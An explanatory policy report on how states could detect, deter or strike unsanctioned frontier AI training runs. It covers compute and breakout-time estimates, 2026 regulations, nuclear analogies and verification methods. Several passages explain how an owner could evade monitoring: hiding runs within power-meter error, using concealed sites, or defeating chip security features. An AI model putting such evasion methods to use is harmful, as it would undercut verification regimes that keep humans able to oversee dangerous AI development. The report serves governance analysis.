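# Deterring versus pre-empting unsanctioned frontier AI training runs

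## What an unsanctioned training run is and what states could do about one

A frontier training run is the computation that produces, or substantially improves, one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Such a run is unsanctioned when it breaks a treaty, a law or a red line that a state has declared. Other states that learn of the run can threaten its owner, impose economic sanctions, monitor the run and wait, or try to stop it by means ranging from withholding chips to bombing the data center.

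*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two reasons why a government might care about a computation in someone else's data centre. The state behind the run might lose control of the system it builds, which would endanger everybody. Or it might keep control and gain enough of an advantage in weapons and industry to dominate its rivals. From this the paper derives Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that rival powers can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a less alarming account of the stakes. It argues that a state that built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks) would still have to turn it into wealth or military strength, and could fail to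 do so. AGI might also arrive gradually and out of sight. If so, a government deciding whether to act would have to guess both how large the danger was and when it would arrive.

### What a run consists of

Developers start by setting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to random values. They then feed the model text split into tokens, which are short words or parts of words. For each token, the chips calculate the model's prediction, measure the error and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This stage, called pre-training, ends after trillions of tokens, when the model predicts text well. Pre-training requires thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place or a few, because they must keep exchanging their corrections over very fast connections. It also uses a lot of electricity. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, a chip released in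 2022, draw about 14 megawatts with their servers and cooling.

The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For a model with N weights that trains on D tokens, the standard estimate of the total C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

because each token costs about two operations per weight for the prediction and about four for the corrections. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on some 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The duration T then depends on the number of chips n, the peak speed p of each, and the share u of that peak which engineers achieve in practice:

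T = C / (n × p × u)

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in the arithmetic that training needs, and 40% is a reasonable value for u. On those assumptions, ten thousand H100s finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and one thousand need about nine and a half months. An actor's breakout time, a term from nuclear inspection, is the time from its decision to go ahead until the forbidden run is complete.

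After pre-training, developers now also train models by reinforcement learning. They give the model tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems or pieces of code, let it make many attempts, and adjust the weights towards the attempts that scored well. Much of the work is generating the attempts, which separate clusters of chips can do with far less traffic between them than pre-training requires. Reinforcement learning can also start from weights that somebody else trained, so an actor who has copied or downloaded a strong model can skip pre-training, the most conspicuous part of the process. A definition of a forbidden run that counted only pre-training would miss such a project.

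### Who could forbid one

A domestic regulator has the most control, since it can send inspectors and go to court, but its authority mostly ends at the border. A treaty binds only its parties. The United Nations Security Council can bind every member state once it finds a threat to the peace, and in 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each hold a veto there, so the Council could hardly forbid a run in any of those five countries. A rival state can also announce that it will not tolerate certain kinds of runs. The announcement has no legal force outside that state's jurisdiction, but it may matter more than the other measures if the state has the means to back it.

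These authorities may disagree. A laboratory's own government could approve a training run that a neighbouring government has vowed to stop, so "unsanctioned" means little unless it is clear whose rule the run breaks.

The fullest draft of a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. The limit is strict enough that, by the paper's figures, two openly available models of 2025 would have exceeded it: DeepSeek-R1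 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Scher and colleagues argue for this caution because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms and data mean that the same amount of computation yields a more capable model each year. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

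No treaty known to be in force makes a training run of any size illegal. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders told their officials in May 2026 to set up a channel for further talks on AI, but that instruction did not limit training. National laws mostly require disclosure of information or set conditions on a model's release rather than its training.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a rule about size. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*), but it can carry on training without approval. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply. These duties apply only to those who place a model on the Union market, although the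 Commission's *General FAQ* interprets that phrase broadly enough to include internal use that affects people's rights in the Union. A company that trained a model in secret and offered nothing in Europe would probably fall outside these rules.

The rules also leave a gap for reinforcement learning. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A developer could use a quarter as much, improve the model a good deal, and stay below that limit. The main threshold is also outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, and the Commission now lists the figure as under review.

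California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Large developers above it must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, but they do not need a permit to train. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require something like permission, through security assessments and filings, but only for certain services offered to the public. The measures do not cover research and development that serves no public user in China.

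The heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary federal accord with President Trump in September 2026. It largely concerns measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. Of these, only the draft SAFE AI Act would also restrict development, by allowing a federal centre to limit the growth of a model's capabilities or the inputs to its development. Most of the act's provisions would take 18 months to come into effect. The Ban Superintelligence Act goes further. It would create a department with power to license all work on "advanced" AI and to define that word, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That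 Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). None of these bills was law in early December 2026.

One American rule does require permission, though for supplying chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November 2026 a supplier has needed an export licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The law firm Jones Day, in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), reads the rule as also requiring a licence when someone uses remote access to train models for entities from those places. The rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance",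 or about 750 H100s according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

That threshold limits computing speed, while the European and Californian thresholds limit total computation. The formula for duration converts between the two. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s take 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and nearly 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese company could therefore stay at the American limit and, in under six weeks, finish the largest run that Scher and colleagues would permit anyone.

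| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 FLOP, model for the EU market | Notice within two weeks |
| California's SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 FLOP | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| China's generative AI measures | In force | Certain services to the public | Security assessment and filing |
| US remote access rule | In force | About 750 H100s' worth of access for listed countries' companies | Export licence for the chips |
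| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP; above 10^24 | Approval and monitoring; prohibition |

### Four cases

What outsiders can do depends heavily on who owns the run and where the chips stand. Four cases cover most of the ground.

An unsanctioned training run may belong to a nuclear-armed great power or to a company under its protection. Nobody can compel such a state through the courts or the Security Council, and it could answer an attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons. Governments may still consider attacking. CNAS advises the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

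A smaller state without nuclear weapons almost certainly buys its chips from abroad, so suppliers can restrict its supply early, and it has less to retaliate with. It is probably also further behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, whereas if both countries paused, the next actor would need perhaps a couple of years. That is a rough guess, but it explains why a bargain between those two countries alone would only postpone the problem.

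If a company is training the model in a country whose government shares the concern and is willing to act, that government can use ordinary law enforcement, such as an inspection, an injunction or, if necessary, locking the building, and no foreign state needs to threaten anybody. But the government must first have a law to enforce, and most of the laws in the table would give it no grounds to halt a run in progress.

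The last case is a hidden project on hardware in a third country. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American chips could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries. The November rule is Washington's response. Later that month the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, to its list of restricted firms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Renting chips abroad is not in itself a secret training run, but it shows how easily a project's owner, chips and host can be under different governments. The host country may not know what its tenants are computing, and a strike on the project would hit its territory.

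American authority over such arrangements is open to dispute. The November rule applies to chips already in a foreign data centre if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. But the Commerce Department used to advise that its export rules covered shipping hardware, not selling computing capacity. The law firm WilmerHale says in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the change appears to expand the department's powers.

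### The vocabulary of response

Monitoring means collecting information about chips, electricity, buildings and people to learn whether a run is under way. It cannot stop a run by itself, but every other response depends on it.

Deterrence means preventing an act by a threat, which can take two forms. In deterrence by punishment, a state threatens harm that would outweigh the benefits of the act. The Commerce Department did this in the November rule when it warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. In deterrence by denial, a state tries to convince another that its attempt will fail. A government that expects a rival's hackers to repeatedly corrupt its training run has little reason to pay for one. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe works mainly by denial, though the loss of an expensive data centre would also be a punishment.

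Interdiction is any act that stops or delays a training run against its owner's will. It ranges from refusing an export licence or cutting a cable to an airstrike on a rogue data centre, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 as a last resort to enforce a ban. When a state interdicts a run in progress, deterrence has either failed or not been tried.

Strategists classify such armed attacks by how near the danger is. A pre-emptive strike forestalls an enemy attack that the striking state believes to be imminent. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, although historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack. A preventive strike removes a threat that may arise later, as when Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in 1981, before Iraq had a nuclear weapon. Hendrycks and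 colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so.

Politicians often call both pre-emptive and preventive strikes "pre-emptive" because it sounds more like self-defence. For training runs the distinction is fairly clear. A run is not an attack, and even when it ends the owner has only a file of weights, which somebody must still put to use. A strike on the data centre would therefore be preventive in nearly every case. It would be pre-emptive only if the state ordering it had good evidence that the owner meant to use the finished model for an attack at once, for instance to disable its rival's power grid or nuclear forces.

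## How computing power differs from a stockpile of weapons

Most proposals for controlling frontier training runs borrow from the control of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. This comparison holds up fairly well, because both are ingredients that governments can withhold. Hendrycks and colleagues also liken MAIM to mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power that attacked another would bring about its own destruction. That comparison is weaker, because mutual assured destruction depends on weapons that are ready for use, and a data centre cannot be used to strike anyone.

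*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) devotes an appendix to the comparison with uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power stations, or to around 90% for weapons. Like enrichment, training is long and expensive, could in principle be monitored by outsiders, and produces something useful or dangerous depending on how far it goes. But the paper acknowledges that the comparison is inexact. Chips do the processing, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and the training data to the uranium. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but AI inspectors could count only the machines, because the data and model weights are files.

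### Chips, fissile material and warheads

| Property | AI chips | Fissile material | Nuclear warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian use | Most of them | Reactor fuel, mostly at low enrichment | None |
| Visibility | Large sites conspicuous, small ones not | Radioactive, leaves traces | Easy to hide singly; bases and launchers less so |
| Supply | A few companies | States and licensed companies | Nine states |
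| Ageing | Outclassed in a few years, still usable | Uranium keeps indefinitely | Decades, with maintenance |
| Moving | Easy to ship, hard to install in bulk | Compact, but detectors can pick it up | Possible under military guard |
| Product | A model with many uses | Fuel or the core of a bomb | An explosion |
| Copying | Chips no, weights yes | No | No |

AI chips are ordinary business equipment, and there are a lot of them. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, puts the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI converts each chip to this unit by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. Much of this equipment does work that no government objects to. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and used roughly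 half of its computing power for research and training and half to serve around a billion users.

Owning AI chips is poor evidence of what somebody intends, because the chips have many ordinary uses. Uranium enriched to 90% has hardly any use outside bombs, naval reactors and a few research reactors, so a state that makes it raises much more suspicion. An attack on a data centre could also cut off banks, hospitals and shops that had nothing to do with the unsanctioned training run.

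The supply of chips can be controlled like that of uranium, and if anything more easily. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei provide the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power. The nuclear trade involves more manufacturers. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 for each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states.

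Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But controlling the factories helps only with chips that have not yet left them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who rely on Epoch AI's records, count 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide and can match 15.7 million to particular companies. They assign another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. The two researchers expect that further work would still leave about a million chips unexplained. A chip registry would reduce that number, though probably not to zero.

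Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage that uranium does not vanish. If a plant ships out less than it takes in, the rest must be somewhere. Uranium also leaves traces. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that inspectors found particles of man-made uranium at three suspected sites in Iran, which the Iranian government struggled to explain. By contrast, a chip that has spent a month on a forbidden training run looks just like one that has spent the month answering customers' questions, and only the logs would differ, if anyone kept them.

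A full-scale training site is hard to miss. Amazon and Anthropic's Project Rainier site in Indiana runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). At the other extreme, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a hundred H100s and their cooling equipment fit in a 12-metre container.

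Chips are easy to transport but much harder to install in bulk. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, and port detectors that might catch nuclear material would not detect it because it is not radioactive. Help Net Security reports that racks of AI chips need between 30 and 250 kilowatts each and that any rack above 100 kilowatts requires liquid cooling. Older data centres cannot provide this without rebuilding. An owner who feared an attack could not quickly spread 100,000 chips among ordinary office buildings and continue training. It would be easier to send the half-trained weights to another large site and continue the run there.

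Chips also age differently from nuclear weapons. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and warheads last for decades with maintenance, which includes replenishing their tritium because half of it decays every 12 years. Chips become outdated much sooner. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have largely displaced the H100 in its sales, and the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, a country that stopped buying chips would see its share of the world total fall by two-thirds in a year. This gives suppliers leverage over a country that wants to lead in AI, but less over one that only wants to finish a particular forbidden run, because an H100 from 2023 still performs as many operations per second as it did when it was new.

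### A finished model survives its chips

A training run produces a file that anyone with access can copy. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a portable drive. Sending them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about eleven minutes.

An attack on the data centre cannot eliminate the model once a copy exists elsewhere. The owner can load the copy onto other chips, and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. For example, eight H100s have enough memory to run Llama if engineers round its weights to one byte each.

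A developer can preserve work from a training run even if an attack destroys the data center before the run is finished. Because hardware often fails, developers regularly save the state of a run as a checkpoint, from which they can restart. Suppose a developer keeps checkpoints at a second site and an attack destroys the first site on day 20 of a 29-day run. The developer loses the chips and any work done since the last checkpoint. With access to a similar cluster, it could finish the run in a little over nine days.

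Nobody can copy a warhead the way they can copy model weights. Each warhead needs its own uranium or plutonium, and if an attack destroys it, the owner has to find or make more. The design survives, but Sastry and colleagues note that designs alone have often not been enough for a country to build a bomb. Weights, unlike a design, are the finished product, so somebody with moderate expertise who steals or downloads them can skip the training and the thousands of chips it required. Sastry and colleagues therefore consider the release of weights a significant threat to any system of control that relies on chips, and they find no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation.

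Destroying the chips after a training run ends would still have some effect. Eight chips can serve a handful of users, but an economy or an army that wants millions of copies needs a great many. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on both the number of a country's chips and the quality of its models. A late attack would therefore limit how widely the owner could use the model and delay the training of a successor. This might thwart an attempt to automate most of an economy, but it would do little about a model that could help a small team design a pathogen.

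### Why chips do not deter an attack

Mutual assured destruction depends on the ability to strike second, which means that the victim of a nuclear attack must have enough warheads left, for instance on submarines, to devastate the attacker. A warhead adds to this ability merely by existing, as long as its owner can launch it. Chips do not, because a country that loses half of its data centres to an attack cannot strike back with the other half. It would have to retaliate with missiles, hackers, sanctions or, at the extreme, nuclear weapons, and if it had none of these, its chips would give it no protection.

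Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that computing power deters attack as weapons do. They describe MAIM as a vulnerability that the superpowers share in addition to the nuclear one, and they list spies, insiders, hackers and missiles as the means of sabotage. A large nuclear arsenal makes an attack more dangerous for the attacker, but it follows from their account that a large, unfinished AI programme gives a rival a reason to attack and no new reason to hesitate.

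A finished model might change this. Chips already running a model with exceptional skill at hacking would be close to a weapon, and copies at other sites might survive an attack. Even then, the owner would need prepared targets, electricity and a working network. An unfinished run offers much less, and rivals have the most reason to intervene before it is complete.

Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted parity and their own vulnerability. An AI race could instead end in one side's lasting monopoly, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, and a state that expected to win would have no comparable reason for restraint. This also makes the history of arms control an uncertain guide here. Daley concludes that AI governance can borrow its methods, such as ways to judge whether a rival is complying, without assuming that the strategic situation is the same.

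### How long a breakout takes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, plans its work around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one bomb. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues define nuclear breakout time as the minimum time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon.

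For a training run, the equivalent is the duration formula given earlier: total FLOP / (chips × speed per chip × share of speed achieved). A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each running at 40% of its peak of 10^15 operations per second, performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size above which California's SB 53 applies, takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it takes about 290 days.

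Enrichment follows a similar formula. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran operate about 5,000 first-generation centrifuges, each of which manages a little under one unit a year. At that rate, enriching enough for a bomb would have taken somewhat more than a year. Iran could have shortened this by using its small permitted stock of enriched uranium and reinstalling some machines, so American officials estimated about a year. By early 2023 their estimate had fallen to about 12 days, largely because Iran had installed better centrifuges and accumulated uranium enriched to 60%.

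A developer who starts from somebody else's strong model has a similar head start to a state that begins with uranium at 60%.

Both kinds of estimate leave out some of the time needed. Twelve days would have given Iran the material for a bomb, but a working weapon would have taken at least months longer. The 29-day estimate assumes that the chips are already running in a suitable building and the developer has prepared the data, done the smaller experiments and made no serious mistake. If the chips or the building do not exist yet, the wait is much longer, and nobody seems to know how long. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions how long a state would need to make AI chips or build a data centre in secret.

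A 29-day training run is short by the standards of inspection. For unirradiated nuclear material that a state could use directly in a weapon, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within a month. A 29-day run could start and finish between monthly visits to a data centre.

A greater difficulty is that AI has no known equivalent of the significant quantity. Below a certain mass, uranium cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, however long its owner waits. But a slightly smaller computing cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time, and small differences in computation tend to produce small differences in performance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) deliberately gives no precise figure for large-scale computing power, because one could suggest that a particular quantity is known to matter.

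A limit on the number of chips is therefore in effect a limit on computing speed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty begins to require approval, and almost five years to reach its absolute limit of 10^24 FLOP. The cluster of 100,000 chips would reach that limit in seven hours.

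### A run that shrinks every year

These times are based on a fixed amount of computation, but the amount needed for a dangerous model falls from year to year as algorithms and data improve.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. In this study, which Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers published in December 2025, they combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta had used the same methods at different sizes, so differences in capability should come from computation alone. This allowed the researchers to estimate k in the equation

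capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

where b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The estimates are very uncertain, ranging across the three families from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Most of the spread comes from k. The Llama 3.1 family gives a low value, which implies a gain of about 20 times a year, while the two older families give 4 and 5. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to about 9, with a range from 3 to 40. They also had to assume that gains are equally fast for small and large runs,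 because they lacked the data to test this.

Other estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. It also cites a figure of 3.2 times a year, but this is based on the falling price of running openly available models, so it measures something slightly different.

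Suppose a treaty is meant to prevent a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The next table shows the situation one year later.

| Gain over the year | FLOP needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 29 days | 290 days | 100,000 |
| 2.7 times | 3.7 × 10^25 | 11 days | 107 days | 37,000 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 days | 48 days | 17,000 |
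| 50 times | 2 × 10^24 | 14 hours | 6 days | 2,000 |

After one year at the central rate of 6 times a year, an actor with 10,000 chips could finish the run in seven weeks instead of most of a year. After a second year, fewer than 3,000 chips could finish it in 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders can still find most undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. On these figures, the run would need fewer chips than that within two years. At 2.7 times a year, this would take a few months longer, and at the bottom of the range it would never happen.

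As training algorithms improve, the members of a treaty could keep lowering its limit in FLOP, but they would then have to monitor a growing number of smaller clusters. They could also try to slow the improvement. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into better training algorithms for this reason, although research leaves even less physical evidence than a training run.

These figures probably overstate what a secret project could do, at least at first. They describe progress among leading developers, who do not publish all their methods. An isolated team might be a year or two behind and would need correspondingly more computation.

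How long a training run remains large and visible also depends on why other states object to it. If they fear that any model above a certain level of capability could escape control or help terrorists, that level is fixed and becomes cheaper to reach each year. If they fear that a rival will dominate them, the rival has to outdo the best models of the day, whose developers benefit from the same efficiency gains and keep buying more chips. A bid for dominance would therefore stay large and visible for longer than a project that only had to reach a fixed level.

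### Chips that serve customers can also train

Civilian nuclear fuel has a built-in safeguard that AI chips lack. A state that wanted to use uranium enriched to 5% in a bomb would first have to enrich it much further, in a plant that inspectors may be watching. The H100s that answer customers' questions during the day can train a model at night if they have suitable connections and software.

Half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was equivalent to about 850,000 H100s. If the company had turned off its products and used that capacity for training at 40% of peak speed, it could have completed a 10^26 FLOP run in about three and a half days. This is a theoretical minimum, since the chips are spread across many sites and pre-training needs very fast connections between them. But the company would not have needed to turn off everything, because an eighth of those chips at one site, with the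 right network, would have finished the run in about a month.

Some chips may be less suitable for training. Manufacturers now design some mainly for inference (running finished models), and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open whether these work well for training. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference chips less useful, because it consists largely of generating text, which inference chips are designed to do.

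A hundred high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s, according to Baker and colleagues, who conclude that a rule on clusters of a few dozen AI chips would have to cover consumer products too. Linking thousands of gaming cards for a frontier training run would be slow and awkward, so large runs will probably stay on specialised chips for now. A reliable count of those chips would show the most a country could train in a month, but finding out what it is actually training would require information about how the chips are being used.

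## How a forbidden run could be detected

To detect an unsanctioned training run, a government has to find the chips and learn what they are computing. It can often find large groups of chips from a distance, but the second step is much harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states have no reliable view of one another's computations, so the owner of the chips would have to cooperate.

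Most plans for such cooperation build on a scheme from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model). Under this scheme, AI chips would occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory, and developers would log every large training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, then repeat short stretches of the logged training to check that it led to the saved weights. Regulators would also track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

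Random sampling works because a large run leaves traces on many chips. If a share f of all chips took part in the run and inspectors examine s chips, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^s

Suppose a country has a million AI chips and a forbidden run used 10,000 of them. A random sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one that the run used. If the run used only 1,000 chips, that chance would fall to 26%, and inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 chips to bring it back to 95%.

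*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, divides verification into four checks. Inspectors would have to confirm that the computations an owner declares really happened, that they obeyed the rules, that known data centres ran no other large-scale computations, and that no hidden data centres exist. An owner who wants to cheat has to defeat only one of these checks and will presumably choose the weakest.

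### Satellites and power data

Satellite images show large data centres clearly, even during construction. A big site needs halls, cooling equipment and often its own electrical substation. These take months to build, so analysts may notice the site long before a 29-day training run begins there. Commercial analysts already track construction this way. Infrared images can also show that a building is giving off heat.

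A state that knows how much power a building receives can roughly estimate the maximum number of chips it could be running. Water use is a less dependable clue. Evaporative cooling uses roughly 1,800 to 2,900 litres an hour per megawatt, but an owner can avoid this by using chillers, which need more electricity.

None of these sources shows what the chips are doing, and a determined state could hide a site underground, under water or inside what looks like a factory. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. They add that hiding a site can create new evidence. For example, few companies know how to build a data centre under water, and a state that hired one would have to trust the company's employees to keep quiet.

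### Chip sales and registries

Investigators can use sales records to try to trace each chip from the few factories that make them. But even a better count by outsiders would probably leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each.

A registry would list the owner and location of every AI chip from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would visit a random sample to confirm the entries, perhaps using video cameras and hard-to-forge identification marks. This should work reasonably well for new chips. For older ones, Scher and colleagues want intelligence services and police to combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data and tips, then move the chips they find to monitored sites. No international registry of this kind appears to exist.

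A registry shows who owns the chips but not who rents them or what the renters use them for. It would still be enough to check compliance with one simple rule, a cap on the total computing power that a state or company may own.

### Inspections

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips and trace the network cables to see how many chips could work on one job. Nuclear inspectors visit plants during construction to check that they match their declared design, and the same practice could uncover a hidden room in a data centre. Between visits, cameras built to reveal tampering could record whether anyone moved equipment.

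All of this is possible with present technology, but no AI agreement yet gives foreign inspectors permission to enter a data centre. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) assume that governments are strongly committed to cooperation, and most other proposals need the same assumption.

Even with permission, inspectors can visit only sites they know of or suspect. To learn what the chips there have computed, they would need records that the owner could not falsify.

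### Devices on or beside the chips

Chips could produce such records themselves. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could make the chip sign a certificate for each job stating which code and data produced which model. Another feature, confidential computing, could let an inspector run an agreed test on a secret model and learn only whether it passed. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested it in a pilot with Anthropic.

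These features are not yet secure enough to rely on against a government. Intel reports that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. A state that owns the chips also has plenty of time to take them apart. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

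Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both sides can examine them in advance and fit them to existing chips. A network tap copies a random sample of the data that pass between servers. Power meters let inspectors estimate how much computation a cluster performed and compare it with the jobs its owner declared. If they estimate 10^25 operations in a month, but the declared jobs add up to only 7 × 10^24, they would ask the owner to account for the rest. They would also repeat parts of the declared jobs on chips they trust, in case the owner had invented some of the jobs.

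This bookkeeping is imprecise, and an owner could hide a run within the margin of error. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed performs about 10^26 operations a month. If the meters were wrong by 5%, the owner could hide about 5 × 10^24 operations, which is five times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Better precision might require a sensor on every chip, or millions of sensors in total. A tap that captured all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced equipment.

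In mid-2025, Baker and colleagues judged that owners could probably get around both built-in features and separate devices until researchers made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues similarly concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. They proposed putting simple, purpose-built devices in data centres and running the confidential tests in a separate data centre that both sides had checked.

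Some companies are already working on parts of the detection problem. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes software by Lucid Computing that reports whether a chip is training a model, and a system by Amodo Design that repeats parts of a computation to check whether the results match. Both need the site owner's cooperation, and neither can find a hidden data centre. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it believes verification is possible, though it clearly has a stake in that conclusion.

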